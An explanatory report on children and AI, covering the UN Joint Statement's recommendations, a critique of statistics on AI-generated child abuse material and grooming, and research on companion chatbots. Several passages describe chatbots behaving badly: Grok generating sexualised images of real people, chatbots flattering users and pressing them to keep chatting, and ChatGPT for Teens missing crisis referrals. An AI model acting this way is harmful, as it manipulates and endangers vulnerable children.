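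| Subject | The company | Its government |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Conduct regular audits and child rights impact assessments: 3(e) | Set up monitoring of AI risks and publish assessments: 1(e) |
| Openness and redress | Explain how the chatbot works and offer a child-friendly way to report problems: 3(c), 3(d) | Provide remedies, liability rules and confidential reporting: 1(i), 3(b), 4(j) |
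| Harmful answers | Build in filters that leave age-appropriate information available: 4(d) | Ensure that AI which children may use respects their rights: 1(h) |
| Emotional attachment | Build in safeguards: 4(f) | Nothing specific |
| Age | Nothing specific | Consider requiring age assurance: 4(c) |
| Personal data | Collect only what is necessary, with a parent's consent, and do not train on it without consent: 5(b), 5(d) | Adopt privacy rules with independent oversight: 5(a) |
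| Access and bias | Make the chatbot usable by disabled children and check it for bias: 7(c), 7(d) | Reduce inequalities in internet access and AI skills: 7(b) |
| Knowledge | Train leaders and designers in children's rights: 10(c) | Teach AI literacy in schools and advise parents: 11(b), 11(e) |

The recommendation on emotional attachment would probably apply even if the company never advertised the chatbot as a friend, because a system that chats in ordinary language imitates human interaction. The company could meet several recommendations with a protected mode for younger users. Krause reports that a child named Emma asked for such a mode at the launch.

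Parental consent would be harder because the company has to know which of its users are children before it can ask. Finding out may mean collecting more personal data from everyone, including adults, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to collect only what is necessary. The statement also makes no exception for a child with good reason not to involve a parent. For example, a thirteen-year-old who wants to ask the chatbot about violence at home might need permission from the parent she is afraid of.

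### What is missing?

The Joint Statement sets no deadlines or measurable targets. It asks companies to conduct audits and governments to review their policies, both "regularly", which could mean every month or every ten years. It also asks governments to provide a "sufficient" budget and "appropriate" training, which almost any government could claim to have done.

The Joint Statement does not set up a body to check whether anyone follows its recommendations. The Committee already monitors states under the Convention, but the Joint Statement gives it no additional task, and no one has the job of reviewing companies. ITU told governments at the January meeting that it planned to involve them in a further phase, but it was still working out how.

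The statement also gives no test for which AI systems are "likely to impact children". A homework app clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the phrase covers software that helps banks decide on mortgages, which children never use but which may affect where they live. The preamble suggests a broad reading, because it includes AI's indirect effects on children among the risks. However, Heading 1 refers to systems that "may be used by children", and the recommendation on audits has no such limit, so a company could reach different conclusions about whether it has to act depending on which passage it read.

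The Joint Statement also does not rank the rights it seeks to protect. Under 6(a), when a child's rights seem to conflict, states should follow due process and determine what is in the child's best interests. This is reasonable for a decision about one child, such as whether a school should monitor a pupil's conversations with a chatbot, but less helpful for a rule that affects millions of people. Scanning messages for grooming, for example, might protect one child while exposing another's private conversations. It also affects adults, whose rights the procedure does not cover.

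It makes sense to leave some of this open, because the countries addressed have very different laws and budgets, and a detailed list of tests for chatbots would soon be out of date. But a regulator that wanted to enforce audits would still have to decide how often companies should conduct them, who should do the work and what should happen when a product fails. CRIN and other campaigners wrote in July 2026, "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do. It is doing it." These gaps make that hard to accept in full, though there may be broad agreement on aims.

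### ITU's other guidelines

When Zavazava told Lennon of UN News about four-part guidelines for parents, teachers, regulators and industry, he was almost certainly describing ITU's *Guidelines on Child Online Protection*, not guidance that fills in the detail missing from the Joint Statement. Those guidelines come in four sets: for children, for parents and educators, for industry, and for policy-makers. Zavazava's list differs slightly, separating parents from teachers and omitting children. But he called them "child online protection guidelines", and CADE's *ITU publishes update on its Child Online Protection Initiative and Global Programme* lists the same four audiences as he did when reporting the guidelines' translation into Armenian. ITU's web page *Child Online Protection* lists the guidelines and the Joint Statement as separate publications.

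The article does not make this distinction and seems to have misled others. *UN urges countries to protect children from escalating AI dangers*, a report by the legal news service JURIST, says that the Joint Statement "set out numerous online protection guidelines". It also attributes to the statement a remark about "collective inability" to protect children, but that phrase is Lennon's.

ITU first issued the guidelines in 2009 and rewrote them in 2020. They exist in the six official UN languages and 25 others, and ITU intends them as a blueprint for countries to adapt to their own laws and customs. But the current edition came out two years before ChatGPT, so regulators cannot use it as a guide to auditing chatbots.

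## How common are AI-made abuse images and AI-assisted grooming?

In a UN News article on the Joint Statement, Lennon wrote that "technology-facilitated child abuse cases in the US" had increased from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024, citing a 2025 report by Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh. Both figures are genuine, but they count reports received by an American organisation, not cases, and most of those reports probably have no other connection to the United States.

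That organisation is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, where companies and the public report suspected sexual exploitation of children. Claridge (2025), in *Artificial intelligence fuels major rise in child sexual abuse images*, attributed both numbers to NCMEC when Childlight's report came out. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives them as counts of reports linked to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Childlight's rise of 1,325% is the same statistic in another form, since (67,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 = 13.26, so it is not additional evidence of an increase.

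### Reports, cases and images

US law requires American companies to notify NCMEC when they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, grooming or child sex trafficking on their services. Companies sent more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025. These companies have customers in many countries, so NCMEC in effect collects reports for much of the world. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of that year's reports concerned users outside the United States and 9% concerned users inside it. NCMEC could not determine the users' location in the rest.

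The number of reports also differs from the number of police cases or victims. One report can contain many files, and the same file can appear in many reports. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. NCMEC says one child's images have circulated for 20 years and appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times. Some reports are also mistaken, because a company only has to suspect abuse to report it.

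Lennon's phrase "technology-facilitated" is also too broad. Nearly all of the about 20 million reports that NCMEC receives in a year involve technology in some way, so a count of technology-facilitated reports would be far higher than 67,000.

The phrase "linked to generative AI" is also ambiguous, because the form on which companies report has a single box marked "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed staff at AI companies, other online services and NCMEC, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick this box for quite different reasons. A tick could mean that a user had made an abuse image with AI, that a user had asked for one in words, or that a company had found a real abuse photograph in data it planned to use for training a model.

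The form also makes 2023 a poor starting point. NCMEC began counting in January of that year but did not give companies a way to flag files as AI-generated until October, so some of the increase in 2024 is probably due to the new option. Reporting rules can greatly change the number of reports. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase of more than 1,100%. NCMEC attributes this directly to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. The increase is almost as steep as Childlight's 1,325%, but it does not mean that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

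### Amazon's million reports

The numbers for 2025 looked much worse at first. That September, NCMEC (2025) announced that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times had already published a higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The newspaper mentioned that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon but did not say what Amazon was reporting.

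Bloomberg reported the explanation in January 2026, in an article that The Star in Malaysia also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had been checking material from the public web before training its AI models on it. It used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and reported every match. An Amazon spokesperson said none of the reports were about AI-generated material. The company had deliberately set its software to accept doubtful matches, which produced many false alarms.

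Amazon's reports did not give the origin of the files, and Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that nobody could act on them. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for flooding NCMEC with reports that were useless at best, and NCMEC for using an ambiguous form and letting the misunderstanding last six months. She calculates that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. A press release for a US Senate bill had meanwhile cited the New York Times article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

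Most of the files later turned out not to be abuse material of any kind. Amazon staff reviewed the year's 1,098,047 matches and confirmed 4,376. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter of 22 April that the other 99.6% were false positives, and the company retracted them.

NCMEC has corrected its total. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gave 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, with a note that Amazon had sent 1.1 million of them. The current version gives "more than 400,000" and divides them as follows:

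| Type of AI-related report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to existing abuse files | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | More than 200,000 |

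The second, third and fourth rows add up to 182,000 reports about people who made, tried to make or possessed AI-made abuse material. Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly involve a finished AI image or video. The 145,000 reports concern real abuse files that users had put into an AI tool. That category covers "engaging" with a file as well as altering it, so it is hard to know how many new images resulted. The last row, half of the total, could include almost any kind of report.

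Even so, these numbers are too large for the most reassuring interpretation of the Amazon affair. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were rare, but that does not fit well with the first breakdown of the year's reports, which NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave two months later. McNulty also told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", but may have been thinking only of reports about training data.

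Amazon's reports complicate the original comparison too. Amazon says that in 2024 it automatically reported 30,744 pieces of content it found while scanning training data and hosting AI models. It probably ticked the same box for these. If so, they make up almost half of the 67,000, and AI-related reports from everyone else rose about eightfold between 2023 and 2024 instead of fourteenfold. The increase the following year, from roughly 36,000 to 400,000, would then be steeper than it appears.

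Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) gives an updated rise of 8,411% in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). This matches an increase from 4,700 to 400,000, so Childlight has sensibly left out Amazon's retracted reports. But half of the reports do not show what AI was used for, so the label repeats the old mistake. Childlight seems aware of the problem, since it warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. HEJNU, a Ugandan website, still gives the outdated total of 1.5 million.

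NCMEC does not appear to have published a comparable total for any part of 2026. It has said that reports from Amazon's AI division improved in the first months of the year. It also told Pfefferkorn that it had started a multi-year overhaul of its reporting systems to allow more detail. The overhaul should make future numbers more informative but harder to compare with those from 2023 to 2025.

A better measure is the number of files that NCMEC's own staff have reviewed and labelled as AI-generated. They labelled more than 158,000 from 2023 to 2025, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. In 2025 alone the staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds, so even if all 158,000 were from that year, AI-generated files would make up only about 1% of the total.

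### What analysts in Britain have confirmed

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse material online and has it removed, found a similar share using a stricter method. Its analysts count an image or video only after assessing it against UK law, so the total excludes suspicions and unsuccessful attempts. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded in 2025, or 1%, were AI-generated. The share was higher for video. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that 3,443 of 63,682 illegal videos, or about 5%, were AI-generated.

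The IWF had counted only 13 AI videos in 2024. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, published three days before the launch of the Joint Statement, reported an increase of 26,362%, based on a provisional count of 3,440. A percentage that starts from 13 is not very meaningful, since five more videos in 2024 would have cut it by more than a quarter. But the jump to several thousand is real and fits the progress of video generators over the same period. Analysts also placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe of three legal categories, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

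The number of AI images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, but attention to videos obscured this. The combined total of AI images and videos grew by 14%. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 AI images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves 7,007 for 2024, and all but 13 of those must have been images.

In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI images in the first half of the year, more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly lower than the number on IWF's own page. IWF's comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year, and 6,310 is still below the total for 2024. If analysts find as many images in the second half of 2026, the total for the year will be about 80% higher than in 2024.

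IWF can count only the material its analysts find and recognise as AI-made. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that they apply that label if an image contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is fake, among other signs. As image generators improve, obvious mistakes become rarer, and analysts may file more AI images as photographs. The count could therefore stay level while the real number rises. The count can also change if analysts search in different places or one offender posts a large collection.

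Melissa Stroebel of Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to detect abuse material, told Fortune (2026) that any such number is "the tip of the iceberg", because it covers only what someone has detected or reported. Thorn supplies its tools to technology companies and has a stake in the subject, but she is surely right that the counts are incomplete, though they don't show by how much.

### What children say

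A survey can find cases that never reach a hotline. In February 2026 UNICEF released the first results of a study with the police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that oppose the sexual exploitation of children. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), sexually explicit deepfakes were made from images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the past year. In some of the countries, one child in 25 was affected. In some, up to two thirds of children worried that it could happen to them.

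The study was well designed. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos carried out household surveys that covered 91–100% of each country, and questioned one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver in each household. UNICEF writes that 1.2 million children "disclosed" such abuse, but that number is an estimate for the whole population based on a much smaller sample.

The survey could understate or overstate the problem. Children cannot report images they have never seen, and some who have seen them will be too ashamed to mention it. Others may count a crude joke image made with an ordinary photo editor, since a child often cannot know what software someone used. The 11 countries come from different regions but do not represent the world, and the survey leaves out children under 12.

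One in 25 (4%) is high compared with other surveys. Childlight's *Into the Light Index 2025* (2025) estimates that 2.2% of children in Western Europe experienced any image-based sexual abuse in the past year, whether or not it involved AI. The two results do not contradict each other, because the countries and questions were different, but the gap is a reason to wait for the national reports, which UNICEF planned to release during 2026, before applying UNICEF's highest rate elsewhere.

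The survey result is also thousands of times larger than the number of victims the authorities have identified. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. Most of the gap is probably due to what each number includes. A fake nude of a classmate that nobody reported would count in UNICEF's survey but would not be in NCMEC's files.

Report Remove is a service for British children that works to block sexual images of them from circulating online. In August 2026, IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reported that hundreds of under-18s who used the service had said the images were fake or manipulated. By October, the service had received more such reports than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The increase could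 partly be because more children had heard of the service. The reports are still useful evidence because they come from the children concerned and do not depend on a company's software or an analyst's judgment.

### Grok

Most counts cover material from many tools. The exception is an estimate for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X. Around January 2026, users had Grok produce sexualised images of real people, at a rate of about one a minute according to an outside estimate cited in CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

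That would be 1,440 a day from a single chatbot. But the estimate covers all sexualised images, including those of adults, and many of them would not meet the legal definition of abuse material even if they showed a child, so comparing it with the IWF's 4,586 confirmed images for a whole year would be misleading. A regulator would need to know how many of the people in the images were children, which can't be worked out from the rate per minute.

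According to NCMEC's records, xAI was also one of twelve companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out of more than half of them the information needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC cannot pass such reports to the right local police force. It says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

In February, UNICEF warned that the risks grow when companies embed image generators in social media platforms, where manipulated pictures spread quickly. UNICEF's statement does not name any company, but it may have had Grok in mind. The warning makes sense, because users of such a platform can make an image and publish it to a large audience in the same place.

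### The harm to children

Much AI-made abuse material depicts real children. Some offenders alter an ordinary photograph of a child they know, and others use recordings of past abuse to make new images of the same victim. IWF analysts often see new images of children they recognise from older material. A woman whose abuse ended years ago may therefore have to live with new images of herself as a child in scenes that never happened.

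UNICEF says a child is "directly victimised" whenever someone uses the child's image or identity in this way. This is right, because classmates or relatives may believe a convincing fake, and the humiliation does not depend on how the image was made. NCMEC lists harassment, bullying and psychological harm among the effects and has heard from many families who have suffered them. These accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it is.

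NCMEC found that in many of the cases with an identified victim, the offender was already part of the child's life and had direct access to the child. In schools, the offender is often a classmate using an app that makes fake nudes. Warnings about strangers will not prevent much of this, and the authorities' advice to parents to keep family photographs private is of limited use against someone who can photograph the child in person.

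Nearly all the victims in the images are girls. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the share at 97% for 2025, and Pandey gives 98% for the first half of 2026, among images where analysts recorded age and sex. News reports described the children in the latest images as aged seven to thirteen, but IWF (2026) mentions some under two.

Fully synthetic images are a harder question because they show no real child. UNICEF argues that they normalise the sexual exploitation of children, fuel demand for abuse material, and make it harder for police to identify children who need help. The last argument is the strongest, because an officer who cannot tell whether a pictured child is real may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist, or may dismiss a photograph of a child in danger as a fake. UNICEF's statement offers no evidence that synthetic images increase demand. Some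 people argue that such images could instead replace real ones, but that claim is no better established.

These images may also not be entirely synthetic, because a model that produces them may have learned from photographs of real victims. IWF says that offenders often train models on such photographs. Developers can also do so by accident. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed files came from the public web, where other developers also collect training data. Amazon removed them before training, and several of its competitors told Bloomberg that they also scan their data, but Thorn says that many companies began asking for help with this only in 2025. A victim could reasonably object to a model that had learned from pictures of her abuse, even if nobody could recognise her in its output.

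### Sexual extortion

Offenders do use fake images for sexual extortion, which Lennon called a new form of the crime. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a sexual picture and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail. Following the advice never to send such pictures therefore no longer protects a child from an offender who can fake them.

It is much less clear that fake images are driving sexual extortion as a whole. NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sexual extortion in 2025. The offender wanted money in more than 50,000 of them, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). But the typical case NCMEC describes does not involve AI. Someone with a fake social media account persuades a teenage boy to send a real picture, then immediately demands payment. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have killed themselves after becoming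 victims of this crime.

None of these totals separates fake pictures from real ones. As with the trafficking figures, part of the increase may be due to the REPORT Act, which made companies report online enticement, the category NCMEC uses for sexual extortion. Still, the extortion victims differ from those in AI-made abuse images, who are almost all girls and mostly younger. If AI were behind most extortion for money, one might expect the two groups to look more alike.

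### Grooming

The evidence is weakest for AI-assisted grooming. Lennon cites "organisations that advocate for children", which report that offenders *can* use AI to analyse a child's behaviour, emotional state and interests and adapt their approach. This is plausible, because language models are good at imitating a style and keeping up a friendly conversation, in any language and with many people at once. But the claim is only about what the technology makes possible, so it doesn't show how many offenders do this.

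Grooming is common, with or without AI. Childlight estimates that 13.5% of children in Western Europe experienced online solicitation in the past year, and 19.6% at some point before turning 18. The past-year figure was 17.9% for girls and 11% for boys. Childlight's 2026 edition puts the figure for East Asia and the Pacific at one child in eight. Solicitation is a broader term than grooming and can include a single unwanted message. These surveys measure what happened to the child, so they don't show whether the offender used AI.

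Reports to NCMEC about online enticement, its term for communicating with a child online in order to commit a sexual offence or abduction, reached 1.4 million in 2025. This was about two and a half times as many as in 2024, but the REPORT Act again explains at least some of the increase. In more than 800 of the reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child. The closest thing to a count of AI-assisted grooming is the category of "other" AI-related reports, which includes exploitation through chat. There were just over 3,000 of these, equal to about 0.2% of the number of enticement reports.

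We can't infer from these figures that only one groomer in 500 uses AI. The 3,000 reports cover several kinds of exploitation, so some may have nothing to do with grooming. More importantly, a message drafted by a chatbot looks like any other message. A social network that catches an adult writing to a twelve-year-old has no reason to tick the AI box unless something shows that a chatbot was used. The cases that NCMEC could not classify may also include some in which a chatbot drafted the messages.

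Police statistics are unlikely to show how common AI-assisted grooming is any time soon. Childlight warns that countries record and count sexual offences against children differently, which makes even the basic totals hard to compare. A crime code for grooming also would not normally show whether the offender had used a chatbot. Trials can establish this in individual cases, for example if police find drafts on a suspect's computer, but they would not give a rate because they only cover offenders who were caught.

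Researchers cannot measure AI-assisted grooming by adding a question to surveys of children, because a child who believed she was talking to a boy her own age cannot know whether a person or a machine wrote his messages. AI companies are in a better position because they can see what users ask their models to write, although they cannot see the requests of offenders who run a model on their own computer. If the companies published the number of grooming requests they refuse, researchers would have a minimum figure for attempts.

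## Do chatbots and companion apps harm children?

Recommendation 4(f) of the Joint Statement asks for safeguards against children's "unhealthy emotional attachment" to AI that mimics people, but doesn't define "unhealthy". Children grow fond of toys, pets and characters in books, usually without harm, so fondness for a chatbot is not necessarily a problem. A reasonable test would be whether the chatbot replaces friends, sleep or help that the child needs. A company can't easily apply that test because it sees only the conversation, but it can control how the chatbot behaves, which may be why most of the new rules are about design.

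The recommendation matters most for companion chatbots, AI systems that converse as a friend, partner or confidant. Some apps offer little else, but a child can also treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a friend. California's legal definition probably covers both. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that it includes systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

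### How chatbots encourage attachment

Many chatbots have a memory. The app saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model processes before it replies, so a reply on Tuesday can include a question about Monday's exam. A lonely child may feel that someone has been thinking about her. A ban on memory would also make tutoring apps less useful, because memory helps them keep track of what a pupil finds difficult.

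Chatbots also tend to flatter. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. A chatbot trained this way may praise a weak essay or take a teenager's side in every quarrel with his parents.

A child can talk to a chatbot at any hour without giving anything in return, which can be comforting late at night. But friendship with other children involves waiting, compromise and occasional arguments, and a child who mostly talks to a chatbot gets less practice at these.

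Some products also try to keep the user talking. The mildest method is to end each answer with a question. Other products offer points for continued use, send notifications when the user has been away, or have the chatbot write that it will be sad if the user leaves. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since people who stay longer are more likely to pay for a subscription or see advertising. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), UNICEF said that children are more exposed than adults to the design and business models of AI but have "far less power to avoid or challenge them".

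### How many children use chatbots?

Four surveys published in 2026 give very different figures, partly because they covered different groups. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) covers ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a study by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The other two surveys are American. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives the results of a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers both that survey and one by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

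| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 10 countries | 38% had used AI at least once |
| Gallup | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | 68% had asked AI for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion |
| Common Sense Media | 1,211 Americans aged 9–17 | 65% had used AI in their free time |
| JED Foundation | 5,500 American pupils aged 9–17 | 90% had used a chatbot |

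UNICEF's survey found that children were about three times as likely as their parents to have used AI (38% against 12%). It did not measure how fast they adopted it, although UNICEF announced the results on 30 June 2026 under the headline *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026). Of the children who use AI, 11% turn to it for advice about worries. That is about 4% of all the children surveyed, so Euronews's report of one child in ten needs correcting. UNICEF finished its interviews in early 2025, so these figures are probably already too low.

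Five of the eight ages covered by the Gallup study are adult, so it can't show that a third of children have AI companions. Having used AI as a companion also doesn't mean that someone has a lasting relationship with it. Among people with AI friends, almost half in Australia rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

In the Common Sense Media survey, 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular ones set a minimum age of 13. About a quarter of children aged 9–12 and nearly half of the teenagers used one at least weekly. But only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", and only 4% of the young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Most children therefore don't seem strongly attached to chatbots, though a small group could be, and averages would hide them. Dazed described an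 earlier Common Sense Media study in which 6% of teenagers spent more time with AI companions than with friends.

### Do companion chatbots make children lonelier?

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study could not show why. Loneliness may lead teenagers to chatbots, or chatbots may take up evenings they would otherwise spend with friends. Something else, such as a move to a new town, could also cause both.

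A longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Moen writes for a company with its own app, but this result doesn't favor chatbots. It suggests a vicious circle, in which a lonely person talks to a chatbot, sees less of other people and becomes lonelier. Even this kind of study can't entirely rule out an outside cause, such as an illness that keeps someone at home.

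Experiments are better at this because the researchers decide who uses a chatbot. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one from the University of British Columbia with first-semester college students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely, compared with about 2% for those who texted a chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Moen also mentions shorter experiments in which one session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. These results are compatible if a conversation with a chatbot eases loneliness only briefly.

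Neither kind of experiment found that chatbots made people lonelier. The harm may depend on what the chatbot replaces. A student who talks to a chatbot instead of another student loses most of the benefit of that contact, but may lose very little if the chatbot only replaces an evening of watching short videos.

All of this evidence comes from adults or mostly adult groups, and a twelve-year-old who is still learning how to make friends might react differently. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data on young people also suggest that those with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse.

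Chatbots are also unlikely to be the main influence on how young people feel. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), apparently about the same Gallup research, reports that safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to wellbeing than online habits. Gault adds that young people with none of the kinds of friendship in the study were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Taking away their chatbots would not give these young people someone to talk to.

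### Self-harm and the lawsuits

The JED Foundation found that pupils who used AI when they were in emotional distress reported worse mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautions that the data do not show whether AI contributed to this. Pupils had to experience distress to be counted in this group, so they would be expected to have worse mental health even if chatbots did no harm. Their suicidal thoughts or attempts may also have occurred before they first used AI.

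Lawsuits give far more detail about individual children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is correct, it is not very reassuring, because a chatbot that repeats a helpline number and then continues the conversation may do little to get a teenager to call.

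Chat records can show that a product behaved dangerously, but proving that it caused a death is much harder, because many things contribute to a suicide and nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. A settlement does not establish the cause either. Lawsuits also don't show how common such cases are. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so some would take their own lives even if it had no effect, and people whom a chatbot persuaded to get help are unlikely to appear in lawsuits.

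Eight US states jointly sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Their case may be easier to win than a family's, because the states could succeed on the deception claim by showing that OpenAI misled its customers about safety, without proving what caused any particular death.

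### What do children gain?

Children mostly use AI for ordinary tasks. Among the young users in UNICEF's survey, 60% had used it for homework, 47% to find information and 24% for translation. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, told NPR that he has chatbots write practice questions and explain concepts his lessons don't cover. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old from Massachusetts, uses them to get feedback on her essays and help deciding which task to do first when she feels overwhelmed.

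A pupil whose parents can't help with chemistry or afford a tutor could gain a lot from AI homework help. But a pupil who copies an answer may finish sooner and understand less, a risk that UNICEF calls "cognitive offloading". The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) surveyed teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and concluded that AI can both support learning and interfere with it. Most of this evidence is about what young people do with AI and what they think of it. Researchers would need to compare test results to find out how much young people learn.

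Children probably also benefit from being able to ask chatbots private questions. A teenager may be too embarrassed to ask a parent about puberty, sexuality or a friend's drinking, or may have a parent who would react badly. A chatbot can give her a clear answer and suggest where to find help. UNICEF estimates that more than two million children in the ten countries it surveyed have asked AI about things that worry them. The survey does not show whether they received good advice, and 15% of the children said they were worried about AI giving them bad advice.

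The benefits and dangers are hard to separate, because qualities such as patience and privacy make a chatbot useful for embarrassing questions but also easy to confide in every night. A rule against all emotional conversation would protect some children but leave others with nobody to ask. This is a good reason for 4(f) to refer only to "unhealthy" attachment, although the word gives companies little guidance.

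### What companies changed

Character.AI ended open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 in November 2025. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added protections in stages. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and receive alerts in some dangerous situations. In January 2026 it announced that a model would estimate users' ages and put likely minors under stricter rules. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for 13- to 17-year-olds. The company's rules for minors prohibit roughly what 4(f) is meant to prevent. They forbid ChatGPT to speak to minors romantically, make them emotionally dependent on it, or suggest that it is conscious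 or has feelings.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the chatbot's responses before and after the new product's launch. Testers from the institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts. They ran one round in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it also generally withheld dangerous instructions about self-harm and eating disorders.

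Other protections failed, and some became worse after the launch. ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases in which testers thought it should have referred the teenager to crisis services. It still talked like a friend to users who treated it as a person. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT asked fewer follow-up questions than before but used other language to invite teenagers to keep chatting, even in a crisis. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

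OpenAI disputes the results, most sharply those on alerts to parents. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversation on such subjects, so the institute concluded that they depend more on a teenager's history than on how serious the messages are. OpenAI says that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the results, because the older accounts presumably had a longer history and had also finished linking. Testing an account that had been linked for a week but had no such history would help settle the question.

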